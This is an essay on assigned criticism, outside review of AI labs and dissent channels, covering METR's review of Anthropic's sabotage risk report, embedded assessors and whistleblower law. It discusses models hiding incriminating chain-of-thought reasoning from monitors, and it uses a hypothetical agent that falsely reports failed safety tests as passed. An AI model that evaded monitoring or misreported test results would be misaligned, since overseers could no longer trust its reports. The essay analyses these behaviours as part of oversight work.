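The oldest form of assigned criticism is the devil's advocate, someone a group asks to argue against its plan. In a related method, dialectical inquiry, the critic also proposes an alternative. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory experiments found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation that nobody challenged. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that past research favours both methods over unchallenged expert advice.

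In an experiment published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues tested whether a devil's advocate works as well as someone who really disagrees. They compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. In the first case, the group didn't know the advocate's real opinion. In the second, it knew that the advocate privately disagreed with the assigned argument, and in the third, it knew that the advocate agreed with it. Groups with the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three devil's advocates.

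The last comparison is the most surprising because that devil's advocate believed the argument and everyone knew it, yet being assigned to make it still seems to have weakened its effect. So if one of the lab's evaluators already doubts the release plan, the release manager should ask for that evaluator's own opinion rather than appoint them devil's advocate.

An earlier study by Nemeth's group suggests that the role can backfire. People who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more support for the view they already held. A team could finish such an exercise more confident in a bad plan and believing it had tested the plan thoroughly.

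These results don't contradict Schwenk's, because he compared devil's advocates with no challenge. When nobody on a team sincerely disagrees, an assigned critic is probably better than none. But the experiments measured people's decisions and ideas in laboratories, so they can't show whether a devil's advocate would persuade a company to delay a product.

### Why a role protects the speaker and weakens the message

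Like a pre-mortem, an assigned role protects critics by making criticism part of the job. An article in Spirituality & Health (2018) argues that people like such techniques because they want the stimulating effects of dissent without the conflict and dislike that real dissenters cause.

The same protection gives listeners an excuse to dismiss the criticism, since they can tell themselves that the critic doesn't mean it and there is nobody to persuade. Nemeth says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that "you can't argue with the person who's pretending". She also points out that one person who challenges a unanimous majority frees others to think for themselves, even when that person is wrong.

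Listeners are partly right to discount objections from a devil's advocate. Suppose one release plan in five has a serious flaw, and a sincere critic objects to 80 per cent of the flawed plans and 20 per cent of the sound ones. When this critic objects, the chance of a flaw rises from 20 to 50 per cent, and when the critic agrees, it falls to about 6 per cent. A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so the objection alone leaves the chance at 20 per cent. The manager would have to study the argument to learn anything from it, which a busy manager may not do.

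This need not conflict with the experiments in which people took bad news more seriously when reporting it was the messenger's job. An auditor's job is to report findings, whereas a devil's advocate has to object whatever the evidence shows. A lab can get the benefits of both by assigning someone to examine the plan, with permission to criticise it and freedom to conclude that it is sound. An objection is then more informative, because the reviewer could have approved the plan. It also helps if the reviewer says which objections are serious enough to change the decision.

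### Two reviews of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on the risk that its deployed models, mainly Claude Opus 4, would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. The report called this sabotage risk and concluded that it was very low but not negligible. An internal team whose job is to stress-test the company's alignment work reviewed the argument in writing, as did METR. A speaker from the project said in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the internal team had access to all the same information and fact-checked everything.

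Anthropic gave METR, an outside reviewer, an unredacted draft of its sabotage risk report on 20 August 2025. METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* ten weeks later. It sorted its objections into minor issues, significant issues that made a claim less certain without threatening the main conclusion, and critical issues that probably would threaten it. An earlier version of the review contained 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version had 3 significant and 9 minor issues, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response.

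METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny. One concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which people and software read for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts, which makes the reasoning a less reliable guide to its intentions. Anthropic first answered that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report.

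This came to light because METR asked a factual question that someone at Anthropic could check, then asked again. A general objection that the company was overconfident would probably not have uncovered it. METR also wanted to compare the company's answers with those of employees who hadn't seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time it published.

The main remaining disagreement was about the same subject. METR thought Opus 4 might have learned to pursue harmful aims almost by instinct, without writing about them, in which case Anthropic's evaluations might not reveal it. METR considered this unlikely and agreed that the risk was low. A devil's advocate could not have given Anthropic that reassurance, because the role requires disagreement.

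Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the drafting and reviews led them to change their account of how sabotage might happen. The work also supported training changes meant to make the models' reasoning more honest and easier to monitor. The team didn't accept every criticism, and published the report without waiting for everyone to agree. Readers can compare the argument with both reviews, which is more useful than a consensus statement that leaves out the disagreement.

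The changes to training don't seem to have ended the problem. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz lists further exposure of chains of thought to grading among the failures the company disclosed.

The 2025 exercise was also easier than a real release dispute because neither review could have delayed a launch. Customers were already using the model, and Anthropic (2025) stated that its safety policy didn't yet depend on the report because Opus 4 had not crossed the relevant threshold. The company would have had a much stronger reason to dispute a critical issue that reviewers found nine days before a release.

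### From a finding to a release decision

Suppose the invented lab's red team finds two false reports in 300 tasks. The lab's response will depend heavily on what it decided before the test, beginning with what it asked the team to look for. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, an outside evaluator examined strategic deception, scheming (covertly working against the developer in pursuit of unintended goals) and sabotage for the GPT-5.6 Sol system card, the document OpenAI published in July 2026 about the model's testing. Readers would learn nothing from a clean result on these about flattery, the fault OpenAI had no test for when it updated GPT-4o in 2025.

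The lab also has to decide who receives the finding. If the two false reports go only to the release manager, the person with the most to lose from a delay controls who else hears about them. The red team should send the same report to the head of evaluations and to an executive who isn't responsible for the release date.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a finding that crossed a limit the lab had set in advance. OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model at that level can, with suitable tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and the framework requires stronger safeguards for it.

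A threshold sets conditions for a release but does not let testers stop one. OpenAI describes independent evaluations as a supplement to those it conducts under its own framework. An outside finding can therefore be important evidence, but the company still decides how to respond.

In the invented lab, the release manager should have to answer each serious finding in writing before the release. The manager could accept the finding and name a repair, dispute it with a checkable reason, or accept the risk under their own name. The red team would then add a sentence saying whether the answer resolves the problem. A written promise makes token listening easier to detect, because anyone can later check whether the lab kept it.

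The answer also has to come in time. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 risk report said about AI automating research. METR wrote in May that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion of very low risk based only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research. This is reassuring about Opus 4.6, but some of the evidence came from releasing the model, and a lab can't rely on releasing a model to learn whether it is safe when a mistake could be catastrophic.

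In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. METR also thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. It published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later.

Publishing a finding lets outsiders see whether the lab answered it, but developers often want time to act first. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could use, but if the flaw is in the argument for releasing a model, a long delay could mean the public learns of it only after the release. When a company revises its argument, reviewers can show what changed. METR (2026),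 for example, reviewed both the February and March versions of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 and described how its two reviews differed.

### Assessors inside the labs

Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests this late could not have caught the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Pre-release tests also can't check a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model.

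In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work within the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The company said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious people or competitors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

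OpenAI followed a month later, naming Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire analyses what happens inside models. OpenAI's terms are narrower, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the documents quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

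| Assessor and host | What it examines | Access | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and how it develops them | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | It can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
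| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model and monitoring records from that run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of the company's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its researchers work with the company, using Goodfire's software | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

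The rule about staff conversations stops assessors from publishing rumours as findings. But it also means the public may never hear about an engineer's unquantified doubt, even if the engineer confides in an assessor. Apollo Research can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to attest to something and explain how that limited Apollo's conclusions.

Transluce's agreement is the most specific about how a dispute can be escalated. Transluce's staff can take a disagreement over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go to the committee directly. The committee also receives the unredacted report. These terms let Transluce bypass a manager who doesn't want to listen, but they don't give it the power to hold a release.

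Redactions have already limited what readers can check. Three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms, so readers know how much is missing but have to trust METR about what it contains.

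### Is red-teaming for show?

In 2024, Michael Feffer and colleagues argued that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every AI risk came close to "security theater", measures that make people feel safe without protecting them much. They found that organisations used the term for very different exercises, with no agreement on what a red team should test or disclose. A company could invite some people to attack a chatbot for a few hours and then announce that it had red-teamed the model, and readers would not know what the exercise had achieved.

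The most thorough reviews are now hard to dismiss as theatre. By late 2026, some evaluators could read unredacted safety arguments, question employees and examine models the public couldn't use. They published their disagreements and often the conditions they had worked under. METR's question about the chain of thought changed what Anthropic wrote in its 2025 report.

Critics now focus on independence and power. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially, but friendship can also make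 someone reluctant to deliver bad news.

METR's published disagreements suggest it will contradict Anthropic on important points. In 2025, in May 2026 and again in November, it accepted the company's conclusion that catastrophic risk was low, which may mean the conclusion was correct. Nobody yet knows how either side would behave if METR found the risk to be high.

Gyges is right about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. A bank can't send its supervisor away for being inconvenient, because the supervisor's power comes from the law. But METR's access comes from a commitment by Anthropic, which dropped its commitment to pause in February.

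OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the new programme falls far short of this, and Transluce agrees that its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and their planned work, but hopes the pilot is a step towards the pledge rather than a retreat from it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

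GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalating concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer, which would combine testing a model with challenging the argument about it. It also warns that the assessments may achieve little if they have little influence on decisions. Developers could show how much influence each assessment had by publishing with it a list of the serious findings and what the company changed in response to each, or why it changed nothing.

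## Formal channels for dissent

Embedded assessors can publish their disagreements with a lab, but an employee who thinks a release is dangerous usually has to object inside the company. A dissent channel is a formal way to do this without going through whoever made the decision. Some organisations treat the objection as a technical disagreement and ask who is right, while others treat it as a report of misconduct and ask whether someone broke a rule. This difference matters most to people who think a plan is dangerous even though it breaks no rule.

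### How the US nuclear regulator handles a technical disagreement

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, lets its staff challenge an established position by filing a "differing professional opinion". *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) sets out the procedure. Employees normally talk to their managers first. They then describe in writing the position they disagree with, what they would do instead, and what could happen if the agency doesn't change course. They don't have to accuse anyone, and reviewers should ignore their possible motives.

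A panel, usually of three experts, investigates. The employee can suggest members, and one of those suggested normally joins the panel. The chair can't be the employee's immediate boss or the next boss up, and the panel excludes, as far as possible, anyone who helped form the disputed position. Before investigating, the panel tries to agree with the employee on a short summary of the issues, which helps keep it from answering an easier question than the one the employee asked.

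| Step | NRC's 2023 target, in business days |
|---|---|
| Screen the submission | 10 |
| Try to settle it informally | 10 |
| Appoint a panel | 10 |
| Investigate and report | 75 |
| Decide | 30 |
| File an appeal | 15 |
| Decide the appeal | 77 |

A case that went through every step could take 227 business days, more than ten months. The panel's conclusions don't bind the decision-maker, who is normally the director of the office that issued the disputed document. Leaving the decision to that director is a weakness, because directors may have to rule against their own staff. Employees can appeal to the agency's top manager or, for some offices, to the commissioners.

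The rules on follow-through are stronger. The director has to explain the decision in writing, set completion dates for any repairs, and tell the employee when the work is finished or late. In return, employees have to carry out the final decision even if they still disagree.

The NRC doesn't accept anonymous submissions under this procedure, but a manager can file one for an employee who wants to stay unnamed and can relay messages between the employee and the panel. A panel that couldn't question the employee would struggle to understand a complicated objection.

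### Cutting the process from months to weeks

Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that in March the NRC cut its target for deciding a differing professional opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Objections to draft documents go through a separate process, which used to take 59 business days. The new target is 11 to 15, and two trial cases took an average of 7.5. Staff assigned to an objection will now work on nothing else, and a new screening tool will rank objections by their importance to safety.

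Mike King, who runs the agency's operations, said staff use the two processes about ten times a year or less and that many of the issues raised are not very significant for safety. Congress and the White House had pressed the agency to work more efficiently.

A decision within weeks is far more useful to someone facing a release date. But the screening tool requires someone to judge how important a concern is before anyone has investigated it, and the employee and the managers may disagree about that. The engineers who needed pictures of Columbia's wing to judge the damage would have had trouble at this stage.

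### What happens to the objections and to the people who file them

There is little evidence that dissent channels change decisions. The Project On Government Oversight's *Stifling Dissent*, a review of channels at US federal agencies, found few public success stories. Some successes may not be public, since Nuclear Regulatory Commission employees can ask the agency not to publish their cases.

More is known about retaliation, though not enough to estimate how often it happens. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) describes an internal NRC study that Lochbaum obtained while working for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. In a 2015 agency-wide survey, 77 per cent of staff said it was safe to speak up, and 68 per cent said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation. One in five had heard of someone who got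 a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view.

A separate survey covered people who had filed differing professional opinions. In 2016 every respondent reported negative consequences, but there may have been only one. The agency-wide figures are better evidence, although they measure what staff expected and had heard, not how often managers punished anyone. The NRC revised its directive in 2023, partly in response to the study. It forbids retaliation by colleagues as well as managers, and a filing must not count against an employee in a performance review.

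### NASA's separate chain of command

After the Columbia accident, investigators recommended that NASA create an engineering authority independent of project budgets and schedules. NASA now has a "technical authority" for engineering, safety and health that runs parallel to project management. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) explains how staff at the agency's Goddard centre can use it to challenge a decision. The two sides agree on the points in dispute, each describes the risks as it sees them, and a manager decides. A dissenter who loses can appeal one level at a time, up to the head of NASA.

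People in the technical authority are also supposed to look for colleagues who may disagree and help them settle the matter before it becomes a formal dissent. This could reach people who would never fill in a form.

NASA sets a high threshold for formal dissent. According to *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older set of NASA training slides, a dissenter needs a sound rationale and must believe the matter is important enough for senior managers to review. Thinking that another option is better isn't enough. Hyde and colleagues likewise expect a well-supported argument based on data. The threshold keeps people from reopening every design choice, but it could exclude a doubt like Boisjoly's before the Challenger launch, which he couldn't quantify.

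A formal process can also end an argument that would otherwise drag on. Hyde and colleagues call it "churn" when people keep resisting a decision without filing a dissent, or delay it by threatening to file one. They give no deadlines and no figures on how often dissenters win or suffer for dissenting. Despite the process, some people stopped contributing to discussions about Starliner because they thought the leaders had already decided.

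### OpenAI's separate tracks for misconduct and safety

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), revised in January, separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. Staff can report either one anonymously through the Integrity Line, which the company's compliance team manages.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Someone intentionally breaks a safety policy | A model goes out with inadequate safeguards |
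| Question for reviewers | Did anyone break the law or company policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
| Timing | Acknowledgement within 2 business days, and normally an update within 30 days | No deadline, but the person hears when the review ends |
| Possible result | Discipline, or a change to company procedures | Referral to senior leaders or a board committee, or a finding that the right people are already dealing with it |

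OpenAI says safety concerns are often best discussed in ordinary meetings because people need a lot of context to judge them. That is reasonable. Another advantage of the safety track is that nobody has to accuse a colleague. Compliance staff also consult relevant experts.

But the reviewers don't have to decide who is right. They can end the review if the release manager consulted the appropriate people and gave them the evidence, even if all of them were wrong. The flattering GPT-4o update might have passed such a review, because OpenAI had heard its testers' doubts before the launch. The policy also doesn't describe any appeal for safety concerns, though employees can go to a government authority at any time without telling the company.

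OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle kinds such as isolating someone. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from the definition. A company has to be able to criticise poor work, but this exclusion could also allow the lower performance ratings that Burris found among restaurant managers who challenged existing practice.

### What Anthropic and other companies publish

In December 2025, Anthropic published a policy for reporting suspected breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns about AI companies, called the policy partial in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The policy's scope depends on what the framework forbids. Before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, continuing to train a model without adequate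 protections could have been a breach, but it might now be allowed.

Other companies disclose less. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a comparison made before Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy, lists xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral as acknowledging a policy but not publishing it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found no public policy at the Chinese developer Z.ai. Alibaba's code of ethics tells employees to report violations to a compliance officer and promises that they will not face retaliation.

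None of the six companies AIWI compared, including OpenAI and Anthropic, published what happened to the concerns they received. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 per cent published statistics about whistleblowing cases.

### A lawful plan that frightens people

Suppose the invented lab plans to have its agent do most of the safety testing on the next model. The plan is legal, the chief executive has approved it, and nobody has hidden anything. An engineer still thinks the plan could cause a catastrophe, because the agent sometimes reports that failed tests have passed.

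Under the NRC's rules, the engineer could file an objection because the plan is an established technical position. NASA would require a well-supported argument, but the subject would qualify. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) explains that a dissent can concern anything "for the good of NASA", a phrase the agency reads broadly.

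At OpenAI, the engineer could raise a safety concern about the plan, but the reviewers might conclude that the right people had approved it. Under Anthropic's published policy, the engineer would have to suspect that the plan breached the safety framework to report it. A misconduct investigator would find no misconduct, and managers could mistake that for a finding that the plan is safe.

A lab still needs a way to investigate misconduct, because a panel of engineers is poorly equipped to deal with an executive who conceals test results or threatens an evaluator. The NRC sends such allegations to its inspector general or another outside office.

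### What California requires

California's SB 53 protects some employees who warn about a plan that breaks no law. According to CalMatters, it covers information that gives an employee reasonable cause to believe the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It also covers violations of SB 53 itself. Employees can take this information to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but the list doesn't include journalists.

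Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains that only employees who assess or manage AI risks are protected when they warn about catastrophic danger. Other employees are protected when they report that a company has broken the law, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, if California law governs their contracts. An evaluator who warned about the false test reports could therefore have more protection than an engineer who found them while repairing a server.

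Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. The National Law Review describes two duties that make these reports harder to ignore. The company must send monthly updates on its investigation and response to the person who reported the concern, and a quarterly summary to its officers and directors, except any implicated in a report.

These duties guarantee the employee updates, but not a particular decision or a delay to the release. They also go further than what OpenAI describes for its safety reviews. OpenAI mentions telling the employee when a review has finished, but not monthly updates. Employees whose concerns meet the law's definition should still get them every month.

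### Protection in Europe and under US federal law

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive protects people who report possible breaches of EU law, so it is less useful against a plan that breaches none. A clause in the AI Act that applies the directive to breaches of that act was due to take effect in August 2026. The European section of OpenAI's policy extends the company's protections to former employees, contractors and job applicants, among others. It also explains that people may have protection when they go public, for instance if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

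The United States has had no equivalent federal law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but that December Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* described new federal protections as unlikely to pass soon. AIWI still called the act a proposal in 2026. A federal law would also need careful wording. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that protection based on public health might not clearly cover unfamiliar dangers, such as highly persuasive AI systems.

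Employees can sometimes use more general laws. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers*, a guide by the law firm Debevoise (March 2026), explains that people who report securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects, if penalties exceed $1 million. This could help someone who believes a lab has misled investors about safety, but it would do little for someone whose company had described a dangerous plan accurately.

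### What staff think of the channels

Some AI company staff have told AIWI that they fear reporting concerns internally or doubt it would help. When AIWI interviewed current and former insiders, it found that a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal channels. Some suspected that reporting would be ineffective, or even a trap. One respondent to an anonymous survey felt uncomfortable asking about the procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using them. A former insider said that managers automatically found out when someone took training on how to report a concern.

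These accounts explain why a channel might go unused, but they can't show how common the fears are. AIWI gives no percentages, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk to it. In June 2026 it was still collecting responses to a larger survey, developed with Coventry University, on what stops staff at six frontier labs from speaking up.

AIWI's ratings don't measure speak-up culture either. They cover only whether a company publishes its policy and the outcomes of reports, so a company could score well even if its employees were afraid to use the channel. The NRC did survey its staff, and the unflattering results revealed problems it could correct.

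Reporting internally may be risky. AIWI cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. However, most people try their employer first. If nine in ten whistleblowers report internally, they would account for nine in ten retaliation cases even if reporting externally were equally risky.

A small number of reports is not a good sign in itself. AIWI also cites a study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, in which companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The study can't prove that the reports caused the difference.

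### Leaks and resignations

AIWI has collected 22 cases in which people at AI and other technology companies made their concerns public. Six of the cases name the person, and in each of those the person tried internal channels first. Jack Poulson, for example, spent about a month asking Google to explain its plans for a censored Chinese search engine before he resigned.

In the other 16 cases, people spoke anonymously to journalists. Some of them disclosed in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. AIWI thinks internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem in this case and four others it summarises. It chose its cases from more than 70 and didn't ask the companies to corroborate them. Concerns that a company resolves quietly also rarely become public, so the collection can't show how often internal channels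 fail.

Anonymity offers leakers limited protection. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could read staff messages, documents and email, and used it to work out which employees had access to leaked information.

People may also leave because they object to the company's whole strategy. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Coxon thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were locked in a race to build superintelligence first. Two senior colleagues still working at Anthropic publicly supported parts of what he wrote. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade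 at more than 10 per cent.

Nolan doesn't report whether Coxon raised his objections internally. But a channel for reporting policy breaches would have been little use to him, because the race he described was the company's strategy. His colleagues' posts suggest that fear of speaking was not their main obstacle. They could say publicly that the danger was grave and still be unable to change the plan.

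### The companies' case for confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to prefer that staff raise concerns internally. A detailed account of how a model's safeguards fail could help someone bypass them, and a leaked training method could help a less careful competitor. OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising a concern from revealing trade secrets, and argues that its technology has implications for national security. It forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

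A company can use secrecy to prevent criticism. OpenAI published its first policy on raising concerns in 2024, after a public dispute over its restrictive agreements with staff. Daniel Kokotajlo had risked about $2 million in company equity by leaving without signing a promise not to disparage OpenAI, according to AIWI.

The argument for confidentiality is stronger when employees have an internal route they can trust, because confidentiality means keeping their concerns inside the company. Labs could provide some evidence that the route is trustworthy, without revealing secrets, by publishing how many concerns they received, how long they took to answer, and how often they changed a plan as a result.

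### Following the three false reports through each channel

Suppose the release manager has decided to ship the agent in nine days, at most seven of them business days, and an evaluator formally objects that nobody knows why the agent misreported 3 of 400 runs.

| Channel | What happens to the objection | Likely position on release day |
|---|---|---|
| NRC, 2023 timetable | Staff decide whether to accept it for review | Screening may not have finished |
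| NRC, 2026 timetable | Staff rank its importance, then review it | A decision is due at least four business days later |
| NASA | A technical manager helps both sides define the dispute, then someone decides | It could be settled, but no deadline guarantees this |
| OpenAI's safety track | Compliance checks whether the right people decided with enough information | The review may still be open |
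| A policy like Anthropic's | Someone checks whether the release would break the lab's safety framework | The result depends on how the lab wrote its limit |
| SB 53's anonymous channel | The lab investigates if the evaluator reports a catastrophic danger | The first monthly update may not have arrived |

Under a policy like Anthropic's, the evaluator could show a breach only if the lab's framework requires the release team to prove that the rate of false reports is low enough.

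Under SB 53, three wrong test reports alone would probably not count as a specific and substantial danger. The evaluator would have to explain how relying on such an agent for safety work could lead to a catastrophe. Filing anonymously might not do much to hide the evaluator's identity if only six evaluators saw the runs, since the release manager could narrow the source to those six.

Neither the NRC's directive nor OpenAI's policy automatically suspends a decision while someone reviews an objection to it. The evaluator should therefore ask for a hold as well as a review, and send that request to someone who can postpone the release. If the answer comes after the release, the lab can only use it to decide whether to withdraw the agent.
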